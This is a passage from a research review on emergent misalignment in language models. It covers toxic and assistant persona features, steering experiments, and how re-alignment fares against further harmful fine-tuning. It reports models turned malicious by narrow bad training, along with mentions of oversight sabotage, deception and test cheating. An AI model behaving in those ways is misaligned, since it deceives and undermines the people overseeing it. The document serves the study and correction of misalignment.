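where g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss L changes with each component of h. If steering lowers the loss, g · d is negative. Training tries to move activations against the gradient, by −ηg for some small η, and this changes the component along d by −η(g · d), which is positive. With g · d = −0.2 and η = 0.5, the component rises by 0.1. Training actually changes weights, which can't move every activation freely, so the calculation gives only the direction of the pressure.

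Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pretraining text, including some who give bad advice. Strengthening one of these characters is an easy way for fine-tuning to make bad answers more likely, and it also strengthens the character's other habits. Reinforcement learning can produce misalignment too, which fits this explanation, because a score contains far less information than a written answer and could hardly teach a new personality in detail.

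The loss experiment shows that the persona was useful to training from the start, but not that it was the most useful direction available. Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as unclear. The change in loss was still a fairly good guide to which data was bad. Ranking datasets by it gave an average precision of about 0.91 out of 1, and ranking single examples gave 0.82.

Another explanation is that the persona's direction overlaps with those of features that fine-tuning strengthens, so the persona gets stronger too, even if it doesn't help the model fit the data. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, moving an activation by 1 along the first raises its component along the second by 0.3. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS models, features tied to data that causes misalignment lie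 closer to harmful features than features tied to other data do. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random did. Both explanations could be right, and a persona that overlaps with the data's features will often also make the data more probable.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-32B and found that the method affects whether training recruits a persona direction. Wang and colleagues trained all of GPT-4o's weights, so their account may not apply to every LoRA experiment.

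The gradient also offers a better way to choose which latents to steer. A latent can become much more active without affecting the answer, and ranking by activation will still put it near the top. Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, scored latents instead by

δ = −(g · d) × ((h − h̄) · d)

where h̄ is the average activation over many prompts. The score is high only if the direction is unusually active and would also make the given answer more probable. With g · d = −0.2 and an activation 3 units above average, δ is 0.6. If either factor is zero, so is δ.

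They took a model misaligned by false health information and collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. They then ranked latents by how much higher δ was for the bad answers. The top 100 included more latents that could steer misalignment than the top 100 ranked by activation increase. The strongest was a "provocative" latent, most active on heated political argument, which raised misalignment by 53 percentage points in a well-behaved model. It was also the strongest latent for making a model endorse a user's beliefs inappropriately. Wang and colleagues' ten latents are therefore probably not a complete list of those that can cause misalignment, so corrective fine-tuning might suppress all ten and leave another cause active.

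### The assistant persona

The original ranking considered only latents that had become more active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Tom Dupré la Tour used the same SAE to examine the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most after training on bad advice. He added each one back to the misaligned models at a strength of 0.4, and several restored good behaviour. Seven of the ten most effective latents concern answering questions, explaining things or giving advice.

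Latent #−1, which had fallen the furthest, worked best. Adding it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and fewer than 1% of their answers were incoherent. The other latents that restored good behaviour all increased incoherence.

Dupré la Tour calls latent #−1 the assistant persona latent. In web text, it responds to instructional writing that reminded him of ChatGPT's usual tone. In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it is the most active latent there. Adding it made answers clear and practical, while subtracting it made them abstract and whimsical.

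Adding a misaligned persona latent to the original model causes misalignment, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduces misalignment. Adding the assistant-like latents to a misaligned model also reduces misalignment, but subtracting many of the most effective ones from the original model does little harm. Dupré la Tour concludes that the misaligned personas cause misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it.

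A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers maliciously whenever T − A is greater than 1, where T is the strength of the toxic persona, A is the strength of the assistant persona, and neither can fall below 0.

| | T | A | T − A | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 3 | −3 | No |
| Original, assistant persona removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Original, toxic persona added | 5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
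| Misaligned model | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Misaligned, assistant persona restored | 3 | 3 | 0 | No |
| Misaligned, toxic persona removed | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |

Removing the protection has no effect if there is no toxic persona to suppress. One simple rule can therefore produce the asymmetry, so the asymmetry doesn't prove that the two kinds of latent work through separate mechanisms.

The fifth row is the most important for correction because the model behaves well even though its toxic persona is as strong as it was before the assistant persona came back. The same could be true of a corrected model, and anything that later weakened its assistant persona could bring the malicious behavior back. Researchers who want to know what correction did therefore need to measure both kinds of latent.

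### Replication in four open models

GPT-4o's weights and its SAE are not public, so other researchers can't repeat these measurements. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* applied the procedure to four open-weight models with available SAEs. The researchers trained each model with LoRA on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and the resulting models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Most of the 200 latents that rose most had no obvious connection to alignment, but in every model some concerned jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or roleplay. Latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

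The researchers used the descriptions to pick about 30 candidates per model. To see whether the candidates could cause misalignment, they added them to well-behaved models, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers.

| | Latents tried | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
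| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

(The paper's summary of these results gives somewhat lower fine-tuning rates for Llama and Qwen than its full list, which the table follows.)

The strongest latent, in Gemma 3, responds to jailbreaks that ask for an "evil" assistant, much like latent #10 in GPT-4o. As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from those whose activation had risen most. Even at its most effective steering strength, the average random latent caused misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. So strong steering alone does not produce the effect. How much a latent's activation had risen did not predict how well it steered, which supports ranking latents by attribution.

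Restoring suppressed latents also reduced misalignment in these models, from 22.9% to 1.7% in the medical Llama model with a latent for statements about the assistant's role, and from 27.5% to 1.3% in the medical Gemma 2 model with one for polite uncertainty. The researchers did not subtract such latents from well-behaved models, so the evidence for the asymmetry comes only from GPT-4o. How strongly a latent caused misalignment did not predict how well it could be used to reverse it. The latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to re-align those models across all three subjects, although another Gemma 2 latent, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, brought misalignment close to 1% in each.

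To investigate where the personas come from, the researchers ran a million web pages through the models and collected the pages that most activated each of 23 harmful latents. Many described villains, domination or abuse, while the pages for sarcasm latents shared a tone but no particular topic. This is only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the models were trained on those pages.

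Fine-tuning on the pages strengthened 21 of the 23 latents but, unexpectedly, did not make the models misaligned without also making them incoherent, even after the researchers had cleaned up selected pages and matched them with suitable prompts. GPT-4o-mini also wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training Gemma 3 on these made it misaligned 10.4% of the time, with under 10% incoherence, while training it on questions and answers based on random pages made it misaligned only 4.0% of the time. Both the content and the format of the training data therefore affect how misaligned the model becomes.

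One explanation the researchers consider is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of building a new one. Training on human prose about villains would then strengthen the persona without attaching it to that role. If this is right, corrective fine-tuning might only need to detach the persona, leaving it otherwise unchanged. The experiment can't establish this, because the synthetic data had a different format from the web pages and was also written by a model.

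### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful training damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep each one consistent. In the explanation given so far, this ability stays intact and the assistant takes on a worse character. Costa and Vicente accept that both changes may happen together.

The researchers asked models to answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers compared four original models, including GPT-4o, with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code.

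The insecure models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o originally chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers, which rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across the four models, a measure of how repeatable the answers were fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning of any kind. Scores on a general knowledge test did not drop detectably, so a broad loss of ability is an unlikely cause.

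The questionnaire evidence does not fit the collapse account neatly. The differences between characters' average answers grew by 70%, whereas merging characters would be expected to give more similar answers. Costa and Vicente attribute the growth to extreme ratings, which spread the averages apart, and regard the loss of intermediate answers as the sign of collapse. Their reading is reasonable, but the data would also fit characters that had become exaggerated and remained distinct.

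In another of their comparisons, the original models rated care and fairness as unimportant when playing toxic characters. The insecure models, answering without a role, still rated both highly, along with most other values. These ratings don't look like a villain's, which makes them harder to explain with the simple toxic persona account. However, a questionnaire may not reveal the character that appears when someone asks how to make quick money.

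To look inside, Costa and Vicente gave three versions of Qwen3-235B prompts describing 1,000 characters and recorded the activations. They then calculated the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where each λ_i is the variance of the activations along one of their main directions. Four directions with variance 1 give 4² / 4 = 4. If the variances are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the ratio is 4² / 10 = 1.6, because most of the variation now lies along one direction. Moving all the characters equally towards a villain would not change it.

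At the last layer, the insecure model's ratio was 10.5% below the original's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the secure model's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap between the two models was only half a percentage point. Each model came from a single training run, and the secure-code version of Qwen3 was a poor control because its coherence on open questions had fallen from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100, lower than the insecure model's 51.2. The way the insecure model represents characters near its output had clearly changed, but the evidence that this causes misalignment is weak.

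The assistant persona experiment limits how severe any collapse in GPT-4o could have been. Adding a single direction brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%, so the model's ability to act as a coherent, helpful assistant must be largely intact. The experiment doesn't test whether the model can still play many other characters, so a milder collapse remains possible. In that case, the toxic and assistant latents could both activate normally in a corrected model that is still worse than the original at telling characters apart.

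Costa and Vicente propose testing this directly by training a model on harmful data while also training it to answer the questionnaires, in character, as the original model did. If the assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, that would show that emergent misalignment can occur without a collapse.

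## What re-alignment did to the persona features

Wang and colleagues re-aligned a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned when they trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained one copy further on secure code and another on correct health advice, and tracked the answers and the persona latents during training. The answers became almost harmless within 35 steps. The persona latents also became less active, but in the copy trained on health advice the toxic persona latent stayed above its baseline.

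### Thirty-five steps

Each step used four examples. The table gives the misalignment score as a percentage.

| Training steps | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 17.7 | 15.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correct health advice | 17.7 | 12.9 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In both copies, over 90% of the misalignment was gone by step 20. Wang and colleagues describe the 0.1% left after secure code as a single ambiguous case. If that means one answer, each score comes from about 1,000 answers, and the 0.5% left after health advice is about five. The difference between one answer and five could easily be chance, so the scores don't show that secure code worked better.

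The published example counts disagree, so it is safer to measure the correction in steps. Thirty-five steps of four examples each make 140 examples, but the paper gives 120 in its text and 200 in a summary table. The 120 is probably the count at step 30, since OpenAI elsewhere describes the correction as taking 30 steps, or 120 examples.

The correction also looks slower when measured in steps rather than examples. It took 140 good examples, against 6,000 bad ones, which makes it look 43 times as fast as the damage. But the bad training used 64 examples per step, so a full pass through the data took about 94 steps, and the correction's 35 steps are more than a third of that. With commonly used optimisers, how far a step moves the weights depends more on the learning rate than on the batch size, so comparing steps is fairer if the learning rate was the same in both phases. *An Emergent Mirage*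 (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also raises doubts about fast re-alignment in general. It found that in an open model most of the apparent speed disappeared once the good and bad answers were equally long.

The source of the good data probably helped. GPT-4o had written both the secure code and the health advice, so the correction trained the misaligned model to imitate the original GPT-4o. Benign data from other sources can increase misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained the ordinary GPT-4o on harmless human-written answers, it became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 steps. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the human answers first reduced both problems. They also trained a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests and initially scored 7% for misalignment. Benign human data raised its score to as much as three times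 that level. The correction achieved with secure code and health advice may therefore not work with every benign dataset.

Health advice also overlaps with the test. Ten of the 44 questions concern health and another six concern dangerous activities, such as scuba diving without training, so training on good health advice directly teaches the right answers to some of these. This overlap is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the insecure-code model was more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy than to give harmful advice. Training on secure code, which has no such overlap with the questions, reduced the score at least as much.

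### Behaviour that took longer to fade

The misalignment score counts only ratings of 4 or 5, so an answer that correction moved from 4 to 3 would look fully repaired. Wang and colleagues also used their broader set of 179 prompts, which covers behaviours such as hallucination and writing insecure code.

Every measure on this set improved during training on secure code, but some took much longer than 35 steps. Some had still not returned to baseline by step 180, when the model would have seen about 720 examples at four per step. A score near zero on the 44 questions was therefore weak evidence that the whole model had recovered.

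The corrected model's scores on these measures depend on the baseline. Wang and colleagues subtracted the scores of a GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned only on secure code. This was meant to isolate the effect of the malicious data, since some faults, including hallucination, become more common after any fine-tuning. But their standard training set had 6,000 examples, far more than 720. Training on that much secure code could have made the control better at writing it than the original GPT-4o. A corrected model that writes more insecure code than the control might therefore write no more than the original did. For faults that secure code doesn't directly address, a lasting gap is better evidence that some effect of the bad training remained.

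After re-alignment, the copy trained on secure code also wrote less insecure code than the copy trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting a model with data from the original domain may reverse the bad training more effectively, while correcting it with other data mainly suppresses the spread of bad behavior to other topics.

The result shows that the health copy had kept more of the habit it learned from the bad data, although its misalignment score was 0.5%. It is weaker evidence that training on secure code reversed the earlier changes. That training would make any model write more secure code, even one that still had all the earlier changes. The wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in small models worked like this.

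The health copy's remaining habit also raises the possibility of gating, where misalignment appears only in the presence of certain cues. The 44-question test has no programming category, so it would not detect malice that appeared only alongside code. Dubiński and colleagues tested corrected models for this kind of misalignment.

### The persona latents during correction

During both corrections, Wang and colleagues tracked the latents that most strongly affect misalignment. The latents' activations fell roughly in step with the misalignment score. After training on health advice, however, the toxic persona latent (#10) decreased but did "not return to baseline levels". They mention no such shortfall after training on secure code, which implies that the latent returned to about its original activity in that case. They plot the gap but don't discuss its size or cause.

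The parallel fall is weak evidence that reduced latent activity improved the answers. The latent may be less active simply because the model has stopped writing malicious text. That explanation is unlikely for the rise, because the latent rose before the score did in the mixed-data experiments, but the fall needs a separate test. One test would be to set latent #10 in the corrected model to its level in the misaligned model and see whether the malicious answers return.

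The leftover activity in the health copy most likely comes from the training on insecure code. After re-alignment, about 99.5% of that copy's usable answers were harmless, so malicious text can't account for much of the activity. The health data is also an unlikely source, because training the original GPT-4o on correct health advice had raised latent #10 less than any of the bad data did.

The leftover activity also fits the mixed-data experiments. There is evidently a range in which the latent is more active than normal but the model's answers to the 44 questions show no misalignment. Adding more bad data raises the latent's activity through this range, and re-alignment may have lowered the health copy's activity into it. If so, explaining the leftover activity doesn't require a special theory of correction.

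A model in this range isn't necessarily safe. The GPT-4o that learned to cheat on programming tests was also in it, and was more deceptive. In the original GPT-4o, steering with latent #10 increased oversight sabotage and made-up facts, though not false claims to have used tools. Wang and colleagues don't report these tests for the re-aligned models. Running them on the health copy would show whether the leftover activity has any practical effect.

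### Why health advice might leave more behind

Training on good answers weakens a persona only while the persona makes those answers less likely. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability

p = σ(u − cT)

where σ is the logistic function, T is the strength of the persona, u is how strongly the rest of the model favours the right answer, and c is how much the persona interferes with answers of that kind. The loss is −log p. Its rate of increase with T, which is also the strength of the training's downward push on T, is

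c(1 − p)

With u = 4, c = 1 and T = 3, p is 0.73 and the push is 0.27. When T falls to 0.5, p is 0.97 and the push is 0.03. The model then answers correctly almost every time, so further training on the data corrects little, even though some of the persona remains.

If the persona interfered twice as much with secure code (c = 2), the push at T = 0.5 would be about 0.09, three times as strong. Secure code would then bring the persona closer to its original level in the same number of steps. This would explain the difference between the two copies, but it is only a sketch, and nobody has shown that c is larger for code. A direct test would be to repeat Wang and colleagues' measurement of how steering changes the loss, using the misaligned model on secure code and on health advice.

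### What an average over known latents can miss

The return to baseline after training on secure code may hide a remaining difference, because the SAE keeps only the 64 largest entries for each token. Suppose the smallest entry it keeps on some token is 0.8. If the persona's entry would have been 0.1 in the original model and 0.6 in the corrected one, the SAE outputs 0 for both. The SAE also covers only the middle layer, so it can't show whether later layers respond to the persona differently after correction.

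Wang and colleagues tracked only latents that they had already found, so correction could have left others raised, or raised new ones. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) suggests that other latents are worth checking. In that study, researchers penalised a set of harmful latents during bad training to prevent misalignment. When misalignment re-emerged, they repeated the search for harmful latents on the new model and blocked an expanded set, which reduced misalignment again. Apparently, other directions in the same layer could also support misalignment. However, this experiment tested prevention. Re-alignment does not penalise particular latents, so there is less reason to expect it to shift the misbehaviour elsewhere.

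A new search would compare the re-aligned GPT-4o with the original across the whole dictionary of SAE features. The number of features to examine might be manageable. In the four open models studied in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, only 7% to 27% of SAE features changed their average activation after fine-tuning, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change.

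### Why the original model is the right baseline

"Baseline" could mean that the latent is completely inactive, or that it is as active as it was in the original GPT-4o. The second meaning is the better one for judging re-alignment. If a is a latent's average activation, the share of the bad training's effect that remains is

(a_corrected − a_original) / (a_misaligned − a_original)

In the earlier example, activity was 0.2 in the original model, 3.0 in the misaligned one and 0.5 in the corrected one, so the share of the increase that remained after correction is 0.3/2.8, or 11%. Dividing 0.5 by 3.0 gives 17%, but that figure includes activity from before the training on bad data. By that method, even a perfect correction, back to 0.2, would appear to leave 7%.

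The original activity of latent #10 may also be useful, because a model has to represent unpleasant characters to follow a crime novel or recognise a persona jailbreak. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4o relies on the latent for this, but if it does, silencing it completely could make the model worse at these tasks.

A developer who wants a model that can't adopt a toxic persona at all has good reason to aim for zero activation of the persona features, not just a return to their original level. But the original GPT-4o doesn't meet that standard either, so a re-aligned model's failure to meet it isn't evidence against the correction. The failure comes from what the model learned from its pretraining text.

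The same point applies to the behaviour of the helpful-only GPT-4o. It started at 7%, so returning it to 7% would have undone all the damage from the later bad training, while lowering it to 0% would also have changed behaviour the model had before that training.

Some differences between the re-aligned model and the original come from fine-tuning of any kind. To attribute a remaining difference to the insecure code, researchers therefore need a control that received the same amount of benign training in both phases. The secure-code control that Wang and colleagues used for the broader behaviours partly serves this purpose. For the latents, the closest equivalent would be the original GPT-4o trained first on 6,000 examples of secure code and then on the same 140 pieces of health advice.

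### In what sense the persona is still present

Whether the persona features are still present after re-alignment depends on whether "present" means that their directions exist, that they are more active than they used to be, or that they can still cause misalignment. OpenAI writes that training on correct answers "suppresses this pattern", which could be taken to mean that the features are suppressed but still present.

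The direction almost certainly exists in the re-aligned models, but the steering experiments showed that it also existed in the original. The same is true of at least one open model. Nadaf extracted a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad fine-tuning and caused misalignment by injecting it. Finding the direction after re-alignment is therefore expected.

The claim that re-alignment leaves the toxic persona partly active is more substantial, but the evidence supports it for only one of the two corrections. Latent #10 stayed above baseline after re-alignment on health advice and apparently returned to baseline after re-alignment on secure code. Both copies began from the same misaligned model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the leftover activity would vary between models or between repeated runs.

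Wang and colleagues do not report testing whether the persona can still cause misalignment in a re-aligned model, and outside researchers can't run that test without access to GPT-4o's weights. The persona probably still can, because the original model responds to the persona direction and such a short correction is unlikely to have disabled that response.

Comparing how much steering the original and re-aligned models need to give malicious answers would reveal more than testing only whether steering works. Suppose malicious answers begin when the latent's activation reaches 2.0. Steering would have to add 1.8 to an original model at 0.2, but only 1.5 to a re-aligned model at 0.5. If the re-aligned health model needed less steering than the original, its leftover activation would have made it easier to misalign.

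The closest experiments altered models by means other than re-alignment. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model to clear the persona subspace, and in the clearest case the misbehaviour came back at the same steering strength as before the edit. In *BLOCK-EM*, the model whose misalignment re-emerged also still responded to steering, though much less than a model trained without the penalty. These results make it plausible that persona features could still cause misbehaviour after re-alignment, which is a gentler intervention than either. They can't replace a test on a re-aligned model, because corrective fine-tuning changes weights according to a different objective.

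Asking a model about itself is no substitute for measuring its persona features either. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examined whether GPT-4.1 models' descriptions of themselves reflect their misalignment and later correction. The title indicates that these descriptions changed after re-alignment. But fine-tuning can alter them like any other output, and a model could stop describing itself as harmful while its toxic persona latent remained raised.

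### Whether the assistant persona recovered

The bad training had also weakened the assistant persona latent, #−1, and steering that latent back up had made misaligned models behave well. Re-alignment might work by strengthening the same latent. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt one persona generally involves suppressing its default persona. If so, training it to resume the default should strengthen the assistant latents and weaken the toxic ones at the same time.

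No published measurement shows whether re-alignment restored latent #−1. Wang and colleagues found that the latent's activation distinguished misaligned models from controls trained on correct data, but they didn't report its activation during re-alignment. The steering results show what happens when an experimenter restores the latent, not whether corrective training restores it.

Adding the best assistant-like latents repaired misaligned models more completely than subtracting the toxic persona latents did. This doesn't prove that the assistant persona matters more than the toxic one. Wang and colleagues point out that the comparison may be unfair, because they selected the assistant-like latents for their ability to repair misaligned models and the toxic ones for their ability to misalign the original model.

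Still, recovery of the assistant persona could explain why the health copy behaved well even though its toxic persona was raised. Four of the ten latents that best restored good behaviour concern advice (directives, planning, lifestyle and peer support). Training on correct health advice would probably strengthen some of them simply because of its subject and tone. Secure code has less to do with advice, so training on it might have worked more by weakening the toxic persona.

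Under the earlier toy rule, a model is malicious when T − A, its toxic persona minus its assistant persona, is greater than 1. Suppose the health copy ends with T = 1.5 and A = 3, and the secure-code copy with T = 0 and A = 1. The differences are −1.5 and −1, so both behave well. If later fine-tuning or an unusual prompt reduced A to 0 in both, the difference would rise to 1.5 in the health copy, making it malicious, but only to 0 in the secure-code copy, which would stay harmless.

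These values are invented, and the real copies could differ in other ways. The same SAE contains latents #10 and #−1, so measuring both at each step of the two corrections would show whether health advice and secure code produced similar scores by changing these latents differently.

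## An open model misaligned and re-aligned in turn

Wang and colleagues do not report trying to make the re-aligned copies of GPT-4o misaligned again. Rao and colleagues tried this with an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, by alternating good and bad training data. About 40 good examples at first seemed to re-align the model and protect it from later bad training, but much of this effect depended on the good answers being longer than the bad ones.

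### Three phases of financial advice

The bad data consisted of 6,000 answers giving risky financial advice. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each of the same questions. They then trained some models on bad answers, then good, then bad, and others on good, then bad, then good.

They trained only LoRA adapters. For an input x, a rank-1 adapter adds

s (a · x) b

to the output of a weight matrix, where a and b are learned vectors and s is a fixed number. It responds to one direction and writes another, like an MLP unit without a threshold. One setup had a single rank-1 adapter. The other had rank-32 adapters, each the sum of 32 such terms, on all the weight matrices chosen for training.

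To measure misalignment, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o-mini score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Misalignment jumped soon after the first bad phase began. The good phase that followed lasted about 700 steps, but misalignment dropped sharply within the first five, or 40 examples. The second bad phase had little effect, and the model stayed aligned. Both adapter sizes gave this result.

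Training on good advice first did not give the same protection. With the rank-32 adapters, a model that began with a good phase still became misaligned in the bad phase, though its misalignment rate fluctuated more.

### The length of the good answers

GPT-4o's safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made each safe answer about as long, in tokens, as its risky counterpart, they could make the re-aligned model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

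The paper is less clear about how much matching the lengths slowed the correction. Its abstract says the rapid re-alignment largely disappeared, but the caption to the length-matched plot still mentions re-alignment, and the discussion describes repeated cycles in both directions. The paper reports misalignment rates only in plots. The safest reading is that good data still corrected the model, but less abruptly and without making it resistant to bad data.

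Rao and colleagues do not explain why length had this effect. Longer answers may have had more influence because they contain more training text. If the safe answers were three times as long, 40 of them would contain as many tokens as 120 risky ones. Alternatively, the model may have learned to associate long answers with good advice and short ones with bad advice. It might then have behaved well on the test questions mainly because it had started writing long answers. Asking the re-aligned model for very short answers would test this second explanation.

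But length can't easily explain everything, because the models that began with a good phase also saw the long answers, and the bad phase still misaligned them. The order of training must matter too, unless the difference is just variation between runs.

Re-alignment is easy to reproduce in this model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned with 12 narrow datasets, each combining one of three subjects (medicine, finance or sport) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment was usually worst on prompts that shared the task of the bad data, but training on good answers from most of the 12 sets brought it close to zero, whichever task had caused it. The experiment did not measure how few good examples were needed, so it supports the claim that misalignment is reversible,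 but not that 40 examples are enough.

Corrective data may not have to be about good behaviour. In an earlier experiment, *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B misaligned by training it on dangerous medical advice, then trained it on 1,600 optimistic questions and answers about the future of AI. Misalignment fell to about its original level. A reader commented that they had not tried text unrelated to AI, so the model may simply have forgotten the bad training. The financial experiment also lacks this control.

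### Turns in the path of the weights

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the moment when behaviour changed. They used a measure from Edward Turner and colleagues, who in 2025 had reported a sharp transition in the weights of a rank-1 adapter as a model became misaligned. If v_t is one of the adapter's vectors at step t, the measure is the cosine similarity between

v_(t−5) − v_t and v_(t+5) − v_t

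The first difference points from the current position back to where the vector was five steps earlier, and the second points to where it is five steps later. Suppose the vector moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0). If it continues straight to (2, 0), the differences are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and their cosine is −1. If it reverses and returns to (0, 0), both differences are (−1, 0) and the cosine is +1. If it turns at a right angle to (1, 1), the cosine is 0. The researchers left out points where the vector had barely moved, since noise would determine the direction there.

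The rank-1 adapter showed one sudden spike, near step 200 of the first bad phase, but the spike didn't coincide with a change in misalignment or recur in later phases. The measure rose and fell repeatedly in every phase, with larger swings as training went on, whether the model was getting better or worse. Rao and colleagues conclude that the measure didn't consistently indicate when behaviour changed.

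If the figure captions are right, the paper compares the spike from the rank-1 run with misalignment scores from the rank-32 run. This mismatch weakens the evidence from the spike, but the conclusion may well hold, because the researchers report the same lack of a pattern in both setups.

Even a perfect comparison would not show that the model's representations stayed the same. The measure records changes in the direction the weights move but ignores how far they move, so it can miss a representation crossing a threshold. Suppose training moves a weight steadily from 0 to 4, and harmful answers begin once it passes 2. The path is straight and the cosine is −1 throughout, although the behaviour has changed completely.

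Gradient norms, which measure how strongly each batch of examples pushes on the weights, were lower in the good phases than in the bad ones. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model resists misalignment and so needs larger updates to learn it. A simpler explanation is that Qwen had already learned to give sensible advice, so the good answers were fairly probable from the start and required only small updates.

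Length could also have lowered the norms. Suppose the tokens in a batch share a common gradient of size g, and each adds independent noise of size s. Averaged over n tokens, the gradient's typical size is

√(g² + s²/n)

With g = 1 and s = 40, this is about 2.2 for a batch of 400 tokens and 1.4 for a batch of 1,600. Longer answers would therefore give smaller gradients even if they taught the model just as much. The paper doesn't specify whether the gradient and cosine plots come from the length-matched data.

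### What carries over to GPT-4o

These results don't contradict the finding that persona latents in GPT-4o became less active during re-alignment. Wang and colleagues measured how active certain directions were, which the path of an adapter's weights doesn't reveal. They also used different data and trained all the model's weights.

The difference in training method may matter. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, LoRA made it broadly misaligned and moved its activations towards a misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning did not make it broadly misaligned and, on the main test, moved its activations away from that persona.

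The length problem is also a reason to check the GPT-4o result. In one health example that Wang and colleagues print, the correct answer has about 100 words, the subtly wrong one slightly fewer and the obviously wrong one about 80. If that example is typical, their good and bad health advice differed much less in length than the financial advice did. But the model they re-aligned had learned from insecure code, so correcting it with health advice changed the training answers from code to prose as well as changing their quality.

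A change in answer length could also affect a latent's measured activity. If the average includes the model's answers, longer answers can lower it. A latent whose activations add up to 30 over 100 tokens has an average of 0.3. If the answer grows to 200 tokens and the total stays at 30, the average falls to 0.15, although the persona has been activated just as much. Measuring the latents on the same text for every version of the model would avoid this problem.

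There is also reason to doubt that the re-aligned GPT-4o would resist a second round of bad data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that a few steps of malicious fine-tuning can fully restore emergent misalignment in a re-aligned model. This agrees with what Rao and colleagues found after matching the lengths, but not with the protection they first saw.

### Corrections of different durability

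He and colleagues tested how well different corrections withstand further bad training. Besides the cheating models described earlier, they trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made 29.5% of its answers to the eight questions misaligned. No specific cue triggered this behaviour, so they corrected it with 500 general safety questions, using example answers written by Claude Opus 4.6 for the supervised methods. They also tried OpenAI's method of training on secure code.

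Their own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), trains a model to recover after starting a bad answer. It works in three stages:

1. The misaligned model writes 50 answers to each safety question, and the researchers keep those that GPT-4o-mini judges misaligned.
2. The model may receive a short round of SFT on good answers.
3. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model answers each question from the beginning and also continues from the first 1 to 40 tokens of saved bad answers. The reward depends only on the text it adds, and each continuation competes only with others from the same starting point.

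Ordinary GRPO rarely gives a model practice at recovering from a bad start, because once the model is partly corrected, nearly all the answers it samples are good.

He and colleagues then trained every corrected model on insecure code again, going through the 6,000 examples up to three times. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three runs. GRPO and PEARL began with a short round of SFT here. Prefix-SFT uses the same kind of bad beginnings as PEARL, but trains the model to copy a fixed correction and a good answer.

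| | Before more insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.45 | 13.31 | 19.11 | 26.52 |
| SFT on secure code | 4.58 | 11.29 | 14.87 | 16.84 |
| SFT on safety answers | 3.83 | 7.21 | 10.48 | 14.82 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56 | 5.12 | 8.86 | 12.54 |
| GRPO | 3.15 | 4.30 | 5.52 | 6.28 |
| PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.67 |

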